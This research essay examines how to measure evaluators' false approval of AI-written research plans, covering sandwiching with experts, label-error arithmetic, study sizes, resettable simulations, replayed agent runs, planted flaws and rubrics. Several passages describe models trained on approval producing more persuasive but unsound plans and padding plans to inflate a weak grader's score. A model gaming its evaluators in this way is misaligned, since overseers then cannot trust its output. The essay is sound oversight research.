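A laboratory that carries out only the plans it approves will never know how many of its rejected plans were unsound. Researchers running a sandwiching study on plans can avoid that gap by deciding in advance to label every plan as sound or unsound, whatever the evaluators think of it. They would then compare the non-experts' verdicts with those labels. They could do this for plans from before and after the model was trained for approval, to find out whether the false approval rate rises for plans as it did for answers.

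The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has asked for something similar, a benchmark of how well AI judges score research advice, with empirical evidence that the benchmark works. AISI says it knows of no earlier work on this question.

### Experts as the reference

The researchers should choose the reference first, because errors in its labels carry over into the result. Experts are the obvious choice, since asking them about a plan takes far less work than carrying it out, but Jan Leike (2023), an AI alignment researcher, warned in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that sandwiching works only where there are experts you can trust. Being better than the non-experts isn't enough. If non-experts recognise 50% of unsound plans and experts recognise 60%, the experts' labels will still miss 40% of them.

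*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) measured how well experts do on a small version of this task. Each test item describes two ideas for the same research goal, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. The forecaster must pick the idea that did better on most of a set of benchmarks. Both ideas came from the same conference paper, so somebody had already tried the plan and the alternative under similar conditions. This provides the counterfactual comparison, which is rarely possible for plans.

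An AI model extracted the pairs, and 16 students checked them against the papers. Over four rounds of cross-checking, the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%. The finished test set has 1,585 pairs. Each pair has at least one idea from after June 1, 2024, when the training data ended for GPT-4.1, the forecasting model.

Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing then judged 45 of the pairs, five to a pair. Most had published on the topic they judged, and they spent about nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45, or 48.9%, which is about chance. The best experts on each topic had a combined accuracy of 60.0%, but Wen, Si and colleagues picked them by their scores on these same pairs, which inflates the figure. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 older pairs and could search earlier papers got 64.4%.

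The experts may be more accurate than this in general. The 45 pairs were harder than the test set as a whole, on which the system scored 77%, and the experts might have done better with more than nine minutes. With so few pairs, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, and the system beat their majority vote by only seven pairs. Still, the result is worrying for anyone who wants to use expert foresight as the reference, because the experts were judging short descriptions of work in their own field.

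The system isn't an obvious replacement for them. It was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%) from unpublished ideas that other researchers had carried out, spending about 103 hours on each idea. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, and no experts judged those pairs for comparison. At that accuracy, more than a third of the system's labels would be wrong.

Follow-up work has tried smaller models and finer predictions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains models with eight billion parameters on the same kind of comparison. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) asks models to estimate the score an idea will achieve. A score estimate could be more useful than a comparison for labelling plans, because it separates a plan that should narrowly beat its alternative from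 one that should win easily.

Experts' own confidence could help in a similar way. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts predicted the results of natural-science experiments in their own specialisms and were right about 20% of the time. They were right 80% of the time on questions they considered feasible to predict and 5% of the time on those they considered infeasible. Researchers studying plans should therefore record how confident each expert is. But they shouldn't simply drop the plans experts are unsure about, since those may be the most likely to fool everybody else.

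The direction of experts' errors also matters. In *Edustories* (2026), a collection of real classroom cases, experts predicted the outcome correctly between 57% and 64% of the time, and most of their errors were mistaking failures for short-term successes. Experts who make the same mistake with plans will approve many unsound ones.

### How wrong labels change the result

Suppose the experts label 100 plans unsound, but 20 of them are actually sound. The evaluators approve 10% of unsound plans and 80% of sound ones, so they approve 8 of the 80 unsound plans and 16 of the 20 sound ones. The researchers count all 24 as false approvals and measure a false approval rate of 24%, when the real rate is 10%. Two thirds of the approvals they count as false were correct.

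If e is the share of the "unsound" set that is really sound, f the true false approval rate, and t the share of sound plans that the evaluators approve, then

measured rate = (1 − e) × f + e × t.

Researchers who know e and t can calculate f if the evaluators are as likely to approve the wrongly condemned plans as other sound plans.

If the experts and the evaluators wrongly approve many of the same plans, the error goes the other way and the study understates the false approval rate. Suppose the evaluators approve 40 of 100 unsound plans. The experts approve 30 of those 40 and correctly reject the other 70 plans. The evaluators approved only 10 of those 70, so the researchers report a false approval rate of 10/70, or 14%, when the true rate is 40%.

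Mistakes like these are likely because experts and non-experts read the same text. Wen, Si and colleagues found that when the worse of two ideas was mathematically complex, it often misled their experts. A non-expert could easily make the same mistake.

Shared mistakes could completely hide the effect of training for approval. Suppose that before training the evaluators approved 20 of 100 unsound plans and the experts passed 5 of those 20, so the measured rate was 15/95, or 16%. After training, the evaluators approve 40 and the experts pass 30 of them, as above. The true rate has doubled from 20% to 40%, but the measured rate has fallen from 16% to 14%. The researchers would conclude that training had done no harm, when it had led both the evaluators and the experts to accept more unsound plans.

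Adding experts helps only with mistakes they make independently. If each of five experts independently mislabels 30% of plans, their majority vote mislabels 16%. If all five mislabel the same 30%, the vote mislabels 30% too, just as a single expert would.

A more reliable check is to carry out a random sample of the plans that the experts passed. If the last example also included 150 sound plans and the experts labeled all of them correctly, they would pass 180 plans, including the 30 unsound ones. If the researchers carry out 36 of the 180 and label them perfectly, they will find 6 unsound plans on average, all of which the evaluators approved. Each of the six represents five plans, so the researchers can add the missing 30 back in and get 40/100. An estimate from six plans is imprecise, but it doesn't depend on the experts noticing what they missed.

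### Choosing the plans

A study of answers can use any dataset that comes with an answer key, but a study of plans has to meet more conditions. The researchers need to be able to carry out each plan and its alternative in weeks rather than years. They also have to write down the alternative, the period over which the plan will be judged and the harms that count before anyone reads the plan. For a machine-learning plan, the standard could be whether it beats an existing method on five named benchmarks within a fixed computing budget.

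The models should write new plans, because published papers mostly describe ideas that worked and the study needs plenty of unsound plans. The researchers can give both versions of the model the same research goals, so that neither gets easier problems.

Some plans will be too dangerous to include. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Carrying out a plan in full is the most direct way to learn what it does, but this could cause the harm that the evaluator was supposed to prevent. Leaving such plans out limits what the study can show. Choosing short plans also limits it, because a plan that takes 100 hours can't contain a mistake that appears only in the ninth month.

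### Recruiting evaluators

The non-experts for machine-learning plans could be biology graduate students, who would understand a plan's aim but lack some of the knowledge needed to judge it.

The researchers could screen and train evaluators on older plans with known results, then pay bonuses for correct verdicts on the new plans once those finish. Evaluators who do well on the older plans might still do badly on the new ones, particularly if training the model has made its new plans more persuasive.

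Each evaluator would read a plan and its alternative within a set time and approve or reject the plan, without knowing which version of the model wrote it. She should also give the probability that the plan will do better than the alternative. If two evaluators approve an unsound plan, the one who gave it a 95% chance has made a much worse mistake than the one who gave it 55%.

The researchers also need the evaluator's verdicts on sound plans, because an evaluator who rejects every plan has a false approval rate of zero. The rate is also zero for a model trained to write plans that nobody would approve.

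### Comparing plans from before and after training

The researchers would train one copy of the model on non-experts' approval of its plans and leave another copy unchanged. The experiment on answers counted only the questions that both versions got wrong. A similar rule wouldn't make the comparison fair for plans, because two unsound plans for the same research goal can have different faults, some easier to spot than others.

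A better design would keep the plan the same and change only the write-up. The researchers could give both versions of the model the same outline, with its method, datasets and schedule, and have each write a full proposal from it. Half of the evaluators would read one proposal and half the other. Whoever carries out the plan would work from the outline, so a single label would apply to both proposals and the researchers would have half as many plans to carry out.

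This design measures how training changes the way a model presents a plan, but not how it changes which plans the model proposes, and a developer needs to know both. The researchers could run this cheaper comparison first, then let the models write their own plans if it shows a large effect.

The researchers would also need a control model trained on true correctness, as in the experiment on answers. This is practical only for plans that are quick to run. For slower plans, they might have to train it on weaker evidence of correctness, such as records of completed projects.

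Finally, the researchers should assign the plans to teams at random, without telling the teams which version of the model wrote each plan or what the evaluators decided.

### How many plans, and at what cost

Suppose training raises the false approval rate for plans as much as it did in one of the comparisons for answers, from 41% to 65%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. They also accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. If each model writes its own plans, the number of unsound plans they need per model is about

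n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false approval rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. For a rise from 41% to 65%, n is about 64.

The researchers can't know in advance which plans are unsound. If 40% are, they need 160 plans from each model to get 64 unsound ones, or 320 plans in total. At 103 hours per plan, that is roughly 33,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 16 people. Carrying out the alternative will add more hours unless somebody has already done it.

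| Rise to detect | Unsound plans per model | Plans in total | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% to 65% | 64 | 320 | 33,000 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 2,150 | 220,000 |

A rise from 5% to 10% is much harder to detect, even though it doubles the number of unsound plans that get through. An institution that must avoid serious mistakes will want to know about changes of that size.

Even if evaluators approve none of 60 unsound plans, their underlying false approval rate could still be near 5%, because an evaluator with that rate has almost a 5% chance of approving none of the 60. Finding 60 unsound plans would require carrying out about 150 plans, which would take more than 15,000 hours of work.

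These figures assume that carrying out a plan once shows for certain whether it was sound. If instead sound plans fail 20% of the time and unsound ones 50%, as in the earlier examples, and the researchers label every failed plan unsound, more than a third of the failed plans would actually be sound. If the evaluators approve two thirds of sound plans both before and after training, a true rise in their approval of unsound plans from 41% to 65% would appear as a rise from 51% to 66%. Detecting that smaller rise would take about 1,040 plans and 107,000 hours.

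They can save some of this work by having several evaluators judge each plan. But verdicts on the same plan tend to be similar, so five verdicts on one plan provide less information than one verdict on each of five plans. With n plans and m verdicts on each, the effective number of verdicts is

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same plan. If ρ is 0.5, five evaluators per plan would reduce the number of unsound plans from 64 to about 39 per model, assuming perfect labels. Even an unlimited supply of evaluators couldn't reduce it below 32.

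Five experts who each spent nine minutes on a plan could label all 320 plans in about 240 hours of combined work, less than 1% of the time needed to carry them out. A sensible compromise is to have experts label every plan and then carry out a random sample of the plans to see how often the experts' labels were wrong.

### Planted flaws and known requirements

In his 2023 talk, Leike preferred another source of labels, which he considered more general than sandwiching. Researchers take a real response, deliberately make it worse, and show evaluators either the original or the flawed version at random. With a research plan, they could remove the control condition. If the original plan is the stated alternative, the researchers know the flawed version is worse because they made it so, and nobody has to carry out either plan.

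A member of Leike's audience objected that evaluators might learn to detect the tampering instead of the flaw. Leike agreed that removing signs of tampering could be quite difficult. Planted flaws are also limited to those somebody already knows about, whereas a real plan may fail because of a fact nobody knew.

Zhou and colleagues avoided the work of carrying out plans by scoring website requirements against a known target. Their system broke specifying a website into a tree of small decisions and asked the user to choose or rank a few options at each step. Users could also say they didn't know or didn't care. The system used each answer to revise the remaining questions, and a strong model then wrote the requirement document.

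With GPT-5 as the writer, the share of requirements met rose from 50% after an ordinary conversation to 67% with the new system. With Gemini 2.5 Pro it rose from 36% to 55%, a 54% improvement according to the abstract. But Gemini met 46% when given only the user's first request, so about half of that gain only made up for what the ordinary conversation had lost. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system met 62% of requirements, only slightly more than the 60% met by a coding tool that asked no questions.

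Language models wrote the target documents, played the users and judged the results in these 37 test cases. The simulated users agreed with human annotators on 68% of answers, close to the 72% agreement between the annotators. One real non-expert tried ten cases and also got better documents as the questioning went on. This is encouraging, but one person is too few to show how well the method works for non-experts in general.

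The researchers also trained the model that asked the questions, penalising it whenever a simulated user answered "don't care". This is close to optimising for approval, yet the share of requirements met rose from 53% to 54%, and adding a reward from the expert judge raised it to 56%. They could tell the training had helped because they had the target requirements.

### Can experts judge research?

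The choice of reference is part of a wider dispute about how well people can evaluate research by AI systems. Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. For example, a football fan can see who is winning without being able to play well, and a shopper can compare smartphones without being able to build one.

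Leike thinks research, too, is easier to evaluate than to produce. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet two review committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Leike also points out that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would already be in trouble, because anyone who found a solution would struggle to convince the others.

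The agreement between committees is weaker evidence than it seems. If each committee accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would still agree on 62.5% of them. The experts in the study by Wen, Si and colleagues agreed with their group's majority on 75% of verdicts, but the majority was right only about half the time. That 75% is also not much higher than the 69% that five people would average by tossing coins.

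Conference reviewers also have an advantage over evaluators of plans, because they read finished papers that include the results. Leike called it an important open question how much easier evaluation is than generation when there is no feedback from the real world, and gave the example of reviewing code without running it. He also mentioned nutritional supplements, which often lack the benefits their makers claim, and most buyers have no reliable way to find out. In his talk, he doubted whether anyone has a good system for working out which economic policies are good.

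His claim also compares the difficulty of two tasks. Judging a research plan may be much easier than writing one, but this doesn't mean the judge will usually be right.

Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI argue that some research tasks have no clear evaluation criteria and that people tend to make the same kinds of mistake on them. They call these *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*. One of their examples is steering a body of research, which includes deciding whether a direction is worth pursuing. Approving a research plan is much the same decision.

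They say that approval doesn't indicate correctness on such tasks, partly because a model that learns from reviewers' approval will tend to avoid the kinds of errors they regularly catch and keep the kinds they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that people rarely make, so reviewers may not think to look for them.

Science has often progressed despite poor individual judgement because later experiments exposed the mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but say the process works less well in fields where hypotheses are hard to test. They fear that in AI alignment, a developer might discover a mistake only after releasing a dangerous system.

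In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith thinks much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating, but that other kinds may be especially hard to judge. Plans also seem to vary in how hard they are to judge, depending on what has to go right for them to succeed.

Leike has since reported mixed progress in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He and his colleagues at Anthropic worked on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 but made little headway. He still expects people to be able to read and understand the work of a human-level AI researcher. If models have poor judgement about which ideas are worth trying, he suggests letting them try many, filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments. People would then approve results instead of plans. This could work well for cheap and safe experiments,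 but a laboratory can't try dozens of year-long plans to find the best one.

Leike's argument is strongest for faults that a reader can confirm once somebody points them out, such as a missing control condition. The experts' poor predictions support Bowkis and colleagues when the question is whether a well-designed experiment will succeed. However, the evidence covers only 45 pairs of ideas, and results near 50% could reflect either a lack of information or a systematic flaw.

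Bowkis and colleagues propose two test beds. The first uses tasks that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard. For plans, this would suit faults that are visible in the text. The second uses completed research too recent to be in the model's training data. They suggest having non-experts work on such problems with AI agents, while researchers vary the teams and review methods to see which reproduce the correct results.

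Researchers could also use completed projects to test the experts before they label any plans. They would show the experts the original plans, hide the results, and count how often the experts approve plans for projects that failed.

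## Substitutes for real outcomes and what each one measures

Researchers who can't wait for a plan's real results can use four substitutes: completed projects, simulated environments that can return to an earlier state, plans with errors inserted on purpose, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a plan. Programmers rarely need them, because errors in software tend to surface quickly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, contrasts software with long-horizon planning, where there is no ground truth for checking whether a plan is the best one.

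### Environments that can be reset

Suppose an AI agent runs the back office of a simulated shop. Researchers can save the shop's state, let the agent carry out a plan, then restore that state and run the alternative, which gives them results for both. They can also run plans that an evaluator rejected, and a simulated year may take only an hour. Within the simulation, this removes the three difficulties of comparison, delay and rejection.

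Results can still vary by chance, because the agent may act differently on each run. If both options succeed about half the time, the difference between their measured success rates has a standard error of about 32 percentage points after five runs of each. With 200 runs of each, which is feasible in a fast simulation, the standard error falls to 5 points.

It is harder to know whether the results would hold outside the simulation. Restoring a real shop's database wouldn't undo a customer's frustration with a late delivery. A simulation of a year-long research plan would also need to contain facts about nature that the plan is supposed to discover.

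*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) used a simulated environment to study how people judge an AI agent's plans. The agent, based on GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out. The researchers knew the correct sequence of actions for every task. They chose three tasks for which the plan was correct and three for which it contained faults the model had introduced itself.

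The 248 participants were in four groups, which differed in whether people could edit the plans and whether they could correct the agent while it worked. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The simulation ran every plan, including those that participants distrusted, so no results were missing because of a rejection.

The table covers the 127 people who could not edit the plans. The last column covers only the 63 who also could not correct the agent, so it shows what happened when nobody intervened.

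| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Imperfect | 84% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Imperfect | 84% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | Imperfect | 94% | 44% |
| Alarm | Correct | 96% | 95% |
| Return flight | Correct | 85% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted 87% of the imperfect plans and 87% of the correct ones. If trusting a plan counts as approving it, their false approval rate was 87%, and their approvals were almost no help in identifying the good plans. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look plausible even when they were wrong.

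A fault in a plan can be as small as the one in the currency plan, which put both exchanges into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one of the exchanges. A participant could have read the plan and agreed with all of it without noticing the fault.

The last column also shows why a plan's quality and its result need separate labels. The agent usually completed the card payment despite an imperfect plan, but it usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request despite a correct plan for Japan. Still, sorting the plans by result instead of quality barely changes the conclusion. The trust rate was 86% for the three plans that mostly failed and 88% for the three that mostly succeeded.

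Letting people edit the plans did not help them tell good plans from bad ones. Their trust matched the plan's quality about half the time, whether or not they could edit it. Editing slightly improved the currency plan, whose average rating rose from 2.0 to about 2.4 out of 5, but made all three correct plans worse. With editing, the share of correct results for the alarm plan fell from 95% to 75% among people who couldn't correct the agent later.

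These participants had little at stake, with a bonus of five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result. The model is also old. A newer one would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the remaining ones would not necessarily be easier to see.

### Replaying a run to score a supervisor

A simulation can also show whether an evaluator's objection helped. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulates an online retailer in which AI agents issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails and adjust stock. When an agent fails a task, a second model proposes a different action for one step. The software restores the exact state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent finish the task on its own.

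The agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. The researchers therefore also restart the run with the agent's original action, which they call a placebo. They run each version five times and calculate

causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action.

This estimates E[Y(1) − Y(0)], with the replacement as the plan and the original action as the alternative. In one failed run, an agent had refunded a customer correctly but sent an incomplete email. Seven of the 13 models tested rewrote the email in a way that succeeded in five out of five tries, compared with one out of five for the placebo, so their causal repair was 80 points. Another model changed the refund, one step earlier. Its version never succeeded, while the placebo succeeded in three out of five tries, so its causal repair was −60 points.

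As a placebo, the researchers restarted failed runs at random steps without changing anything, and the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this placebo, the supervisor would have received credit for those recoveries.

Canale and Soulis also tested live supervision, which is closer to approving proposals. The supervisor saw each irreversible action before it happened and could approve it or, once per run, replace it. It had no access to the run's outcome. The test included 62 runs heading for failure and 25 heading for success.

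| Supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention | Rise in success on failing runs | Succeeding runs with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

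A study that counted only objections would have scored these supervisors as nearly perfect on the failing runs. Replay shows that most interventions did not prevent failure, because the supervisor objected to the wrong action or replaced it with one that was no better.

The last column covers interventions in runs that would have succeeded, which can't be identified from ordinary records. Here the researchers knew that each run had succeeded without help, and they could see the effect of interrupting it. Interruptions did almost no harm, because the agent usually completed the task anyway. The average effects were between 0 and 0.8 points in the supervisor's favour. Interruptions could do much more harm in other settings, so the researchers also deducted five points for each one.

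GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points on causal repair when it was given the whole run and told that the run had failed, compared with 30.6 live. The three other models tested in both roles showed no clear difference. Still, testing evaluators only on known failures could mislead, since finding a mistake afterwards may be easier than stopping it in time.

The sample favours clear cases because the researchers kept a failure only if the agent recovered by itself at most 20% of the time, and a success only if it recurred at least 80% of the time. Supervisors might make more mistakes on runs that could go either way. All the runs come from one simulated business, and each intervention replaces a single action rather than a whole plan.

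### Trying every option

Replay scores only the options that somebody proposes. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tried every permitted kind of action from each saved state in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which an agent talks to a user and operates software tools. Each of the 1,036 decision points allowed some or all of four kinds of action: asking the user a question, looking something up, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one.

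The researchers copied the saved state for each option, forced the agent to take that option for one turn, and then let it continue as usual. They scored each result by whether the task succeeded, minus penalties for the cost of the interaction and for unauthorised irreversible actions. This produced 3,115 scored outcomes, and no option was left out because an evaluator had preferred another.

They ran each option only once to make these labels. When they repeated the labelling three times on 725 of the decision points, the best option changed at 345 of them, nearly half. Some of those changes were probably between options of almost equal value. Even so, a researcher who treated the winner of a single run as the correct choice would often be wrong, although nothing was hidden and both options started from the same state.

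Each label also describes a single intervention followed by the agent's normal behaviour. A controller trained on these labels was then used to choose the agent's actions. When it could intervene throughout a task, it did so at 93% of decision points, and the overall score fell by 0.07. When it handed control back after making the same choice three times in a row, the score rose by 0.03. So an intervention that helps once may do harm when a supervisor keeps repeating it. Even with the rule for handing back control, unauthorised irreversible actions became more common in the evaluations that reported them, so a higher score did not mean safer behaviour.

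### Completed projects

Testing an evaluator on completed projects removes the delay, because the results are already known. It also provides a comparison if two teams tried different plans for the same goal.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* does this with 11,488 pairs of ideas. The ideas come from papers listed on Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods by their benchmark scores. An AI model read each paper and described its idea without the results, the authors' names or the year. Each pair has two ideas for the same benchmark and a label marking which one scored higher.

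The researchers checked the descriptions in the test set by hand. About 4% were incomplete and 8% contained errors, some of them serious. One described a component that the original method did not have. The researchers corrected or removed these descriptions.

A model with eight billion parameters picked the better idea in 77.1% of test pairs after training on the other pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. But the researchers had left out pairs whose scores were less than 0.8 standard deviations apart. The model would probably do worse if these close pairs were included, and a laboratory choosing between two promising plans may face similarly close choices most of the time.

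The comparison is also less controlled than running two plans from one saved state. The ideas in a pair may come from different papers, and one team may have had more computing power or spent longer adjusting its method. The label shows which published result was better, but the idea may be only part of the reason.

#### When the evaluator already knows the result

An AI evaluator's training data may include accounts of a completed project. The evaluator can then reject an unsound plan by recalling that the project failed. This *leakage* makes the evaluator look better at predicting outcomes than it is.

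Suppose an evaluator approves 40% of unsound plans whose results it doesn't know. If it recognizes 30% of the unsound plans in a test, remembers that they failed, and rejects them all, its measured false approval rate is 0.7 × 40%, or 28%. Its rate on new plans would still be 40%.

Removing names and results from the descriptions helps, but a model may still recognise a distinctive method. It is safer to use projects that finished after the model's training data ends. The study's second test set contains 705 pairs from papers published in 2024 or later, in fields such as speech synthesis and chemistry. That is late enough for some models but not all, because a model released in 2025 could easily have been trained on papers from 2024.

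Leakage can also occur between the training and test sets. The researchers kept each idea in only one of the two sets, so the model could not memorise which ideas had won. But they deliberately included ideas from the same years in both. If a new type of network beat older ones throughout 2021, a model could learn this from the 2021 training pairs and apply it to the 2021 test pairs. An evaluator judging those ideas at the start of 2021 would not have known this. Testing only on ideas from years after the training data avoids this leakage and is closer to the real task of judging next year's plans.

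#### Projects that never happened

Completed projects leave out the plans that funders rejected, so results for rejected plans are still missing, but because of the funders' earlier decisions rather than those of the reviewer being checked. Leaving out these plans can change the false approval rate a great deal.

Suppose there are 400 unsound plans, 300 with an obvious fault and 100 with a subtle one. An evaluator approves 10% of the plans with obvious faults and 70% of those with subtle faults, or 100 plans in all, so her false approval rate is 25%. But funders have already rejected most of the plans with obvious faults, so only 30 of those go ahead, along with 80 of the plans with subtle faults.

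| Fault | Unsound plans | Approved by the evaluator | Funded | Funded and approved by the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 300 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Subtle | 100 | 70 | 80 | 56 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 110 | 59 |

A test on the funded projects would give a false approval rate of 59/110, or 54%. That rate is correct for an evaluator who only receives plans that funders have already approved, but it is more than twice the correct rate for one who reads all the plans.

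Publication removes more projects, and this selection depends on the results. A laboratory may never write up a failed experiment, while an unsound plan that happened to work can become a paper. In the dataset of idea pairs, even the losing ideas were good enough to appear in a public ranking, so the test measures how well a model can tell better published ideas from worse ones. Abandoned ideas might be easier or harder to recognise, and nobody can tell which from the published ones.

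A funder could reduce the second problem by collecting the results of every project it pays for, published or not. It would still have no results for the applications it turned down.

### Planted flaws

Planted flaws, which Leike favoured as a source of labels, give researchers an exact count of the errors. Suppose they damage 100 of 200 research plans at random, for example by cutting the number of patients in a medical study, and give all 200 to an evaluator. If she approves 20 of the 100 damaged plans, she has missed 20% of the planted flaws. The undamaged plans show how often she objects to a plan with no planted flaw.

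Inserting flaws removes all three difficulties for those flaws when the alternative is the original plan. But a plan with too few patients may be worse than the original and still better than the laboratory's existing project. If the laboratory is choosing between the damaged plan and the existing project, approving the damaged plan could be the right decision.

The restriction to flaws that somebody thought of can cause a larger error. Suppose the evaluator misses 10% of planted flaws, and flaws of those kinds account for 30% of the unsound plans she receives in her normal work. Her overall false approval rate is

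0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × x,

where x is her rate for all the other unsound plans. If x is 60%, the overall rate is 45%. If nobody knows x, the overall rate could be anywhere from 3% to 73%, even though the researchers measured the first part exactly.

Results can differ a lot even among planted flaws, as they did between tasks in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Researchers can make the choice of flaws less arbitrary by studying why real projects failed and planting the same kinds of error. For example, Si and colleagues found AI-written ideas that depended on missing or unsuitable datasets, so a test for AI-written plans should include some plans with that flaw. Researchers still can't plant the errors behind failures that nobody has explained.

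Planted flaws can also help estimate how many genuine ones remain. Suppose a reviewer finds 80 of 100 planted flaws and 40 genuine ones in the same plans. If she is equally good at finding both kinds, the 40 are 80% of the genuine flaws, so there are about 50 and she has missed 10. If she finds only 40% of the genuine flaws, there are 100 and she has missed 60. Genuine flaws are probably harder to find on average, since the plan's author missed them too, so the estimate of 10 is likely too low.

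An AI evaluator may learn to recognise signs of tampering, and success with planted examples may not carry over to ordinary mistakes. The probe, for example, detected planted deception but not the errors produced by approval training. Researchers can avoid this by putting the difficulty in the task and letting the agent make its own mistakes. Canale and Soulis put traps in their simulated retailer, such as an outdated refund policy, two customers with the same name and an important memo with a dull title. The agents made the resulting errors themselves, so there was no edited text for a supervisor to recognise.

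But natural mistakes become harder to collect as agents improve. With the same approach, 210 attempts by a stronger agent produced only three failures that it repeated reliably enough to become candidates, and none passed the later checks. A weaker agent had produced 21 usable failures on the first 20 of the same 70 tasks. Researchers who need many mistakes from a strong agent may have to insert them.

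### Rubrics

A rubric breaks the judgement of a plan into smaller questions, such as whether the plan includes a suitable comparison or stays within the budget. A grader can answer these for every plan, including rejected ones, without waiting for its outcome. However, the resulting score is a judgement of the plan's text and does not measure what the plan or its alternative would have produced.

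Goel and colleagues used an AI model to write ten criteria for each research goal, based on a published paper that had pursued that goal. For each criterion, the grader also checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific, well justified and not wasteful. A criterion counted as met only if that part violated none of the guidelines.

Training on this score produced plans that experts preferred in 70% of comparisons and expected to lead to better research outcomes in 73%. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes per comparison.

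The experts judged that the trained model's plans met 79.8% of the criteria and the original model's 73.8%. Both figures are probably too high. The researchers noticed that the experts tended to count a criterion as met if the plan addressed it even imperfectly. Mentioning a control group is much easier than designing one that works, and a lenient grader may give the same mark for both.

But the experts found the trained model's plan clearer to carry out in only 44% of comparisons and more feasible in only 36%. So the plans covered more requirements but also became more complicated, which could matter a great deal to whoever has to follow them.

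The grader is part of the explanation. As training went on, it gave the plans higher marks for efficient use of money and effort, while a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave them lower ones. After about 120 training steps, the two graders' overall scores also began to diverge. Later plans contained superfluous details, which the researchers think may have wrongly raised the weaker grader's scores, so they used the version from step 100 for their main results. They also had to limit the plans to 750 words because longer plans meet more criteria by chance.

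The criteria seem reasonable, and the experts considered 84% of them necessary for a good plan. But a low score doesn't show that a plan would fail. The researchers had an AI model summarise the approach taken in each original paper, and in one set of tests these summaries met only 24.1% of the criteria, while a small trained model's plans met 29.7%. The original approaches had worked well enough to publish, and the summaries scored low mainly because they were vague.

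Criteria can also be too easy to meet. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, the goal is a fully automated system and the first criterion is that the system be fully automated, so a model can meet it by repeating the question. Wang and colleagues call this *criterion leakage*, which is different from a model remembering a project's result. They found that a reader could infer between 11.9% and 34.1% of the criteria in existing datasets from the question alone.

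The *PaperGym* method assumes that a research plan has no verifiable answer and is designed to make the rubric harder to exploit. One AI model writes the question from a paper's goal and background, and another writes the criteria using a reference answer drawn from the paper's method and experiments. This reduced leakage to 3.7%. Some overlap between the question and the criteria is harmless, because a good plan has to follow the instructions. But when a third of the criteria repeat the question, a high score may show little more than that the planner read the question carefully.

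Training three small models on these rubrics raised their average score, as given by an AI judge, by about five points out of 100 across five benchmarks. To check that such judges are consistent, Wang and colleagues compared a small model with a much larger one, and the two agreed on nearly 80% of criteria. But two judges can agree that a plan describes a suitable experiment even if the experiment would fail.

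A rubric taken from one paper may also lead graders to undervalue other good approaches. If the original team used a randomised trial, a grader may mark down a plan that reaches the same answer by studying existing records. When Wang and colleagues criticise training a model to imitate one reference plan, they point out that a research question has many valid plans. But their specific criteria still draw on what a single team did.

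Both studies measure agreement with criteria, not the results of carrying out the plans. Researchers could test whether scores predict results by grading the original plans of completed projects and checking whether the projects with higher-scoring plans did better. If they did, the rubric would at least be useful for forecasting the results of similar projects. If not, a rise in the score would be weak evidence that training had produced sounder plans.

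### How the substitutes compare

| Substitute | Difficulty removed | Difficulty left | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment that can be reset | Comparison, delay and rejection, within the simulation | Real results may differ from simulated ones | Expensive to build, then several runs of each option |
| Completed projects | Delay, and comparison if somebody tried both options under similar conditions | Rejection, because unfunded and unpublished projects are missing; the evaluator may also know the results | Collecting and checking records, then little per plan |
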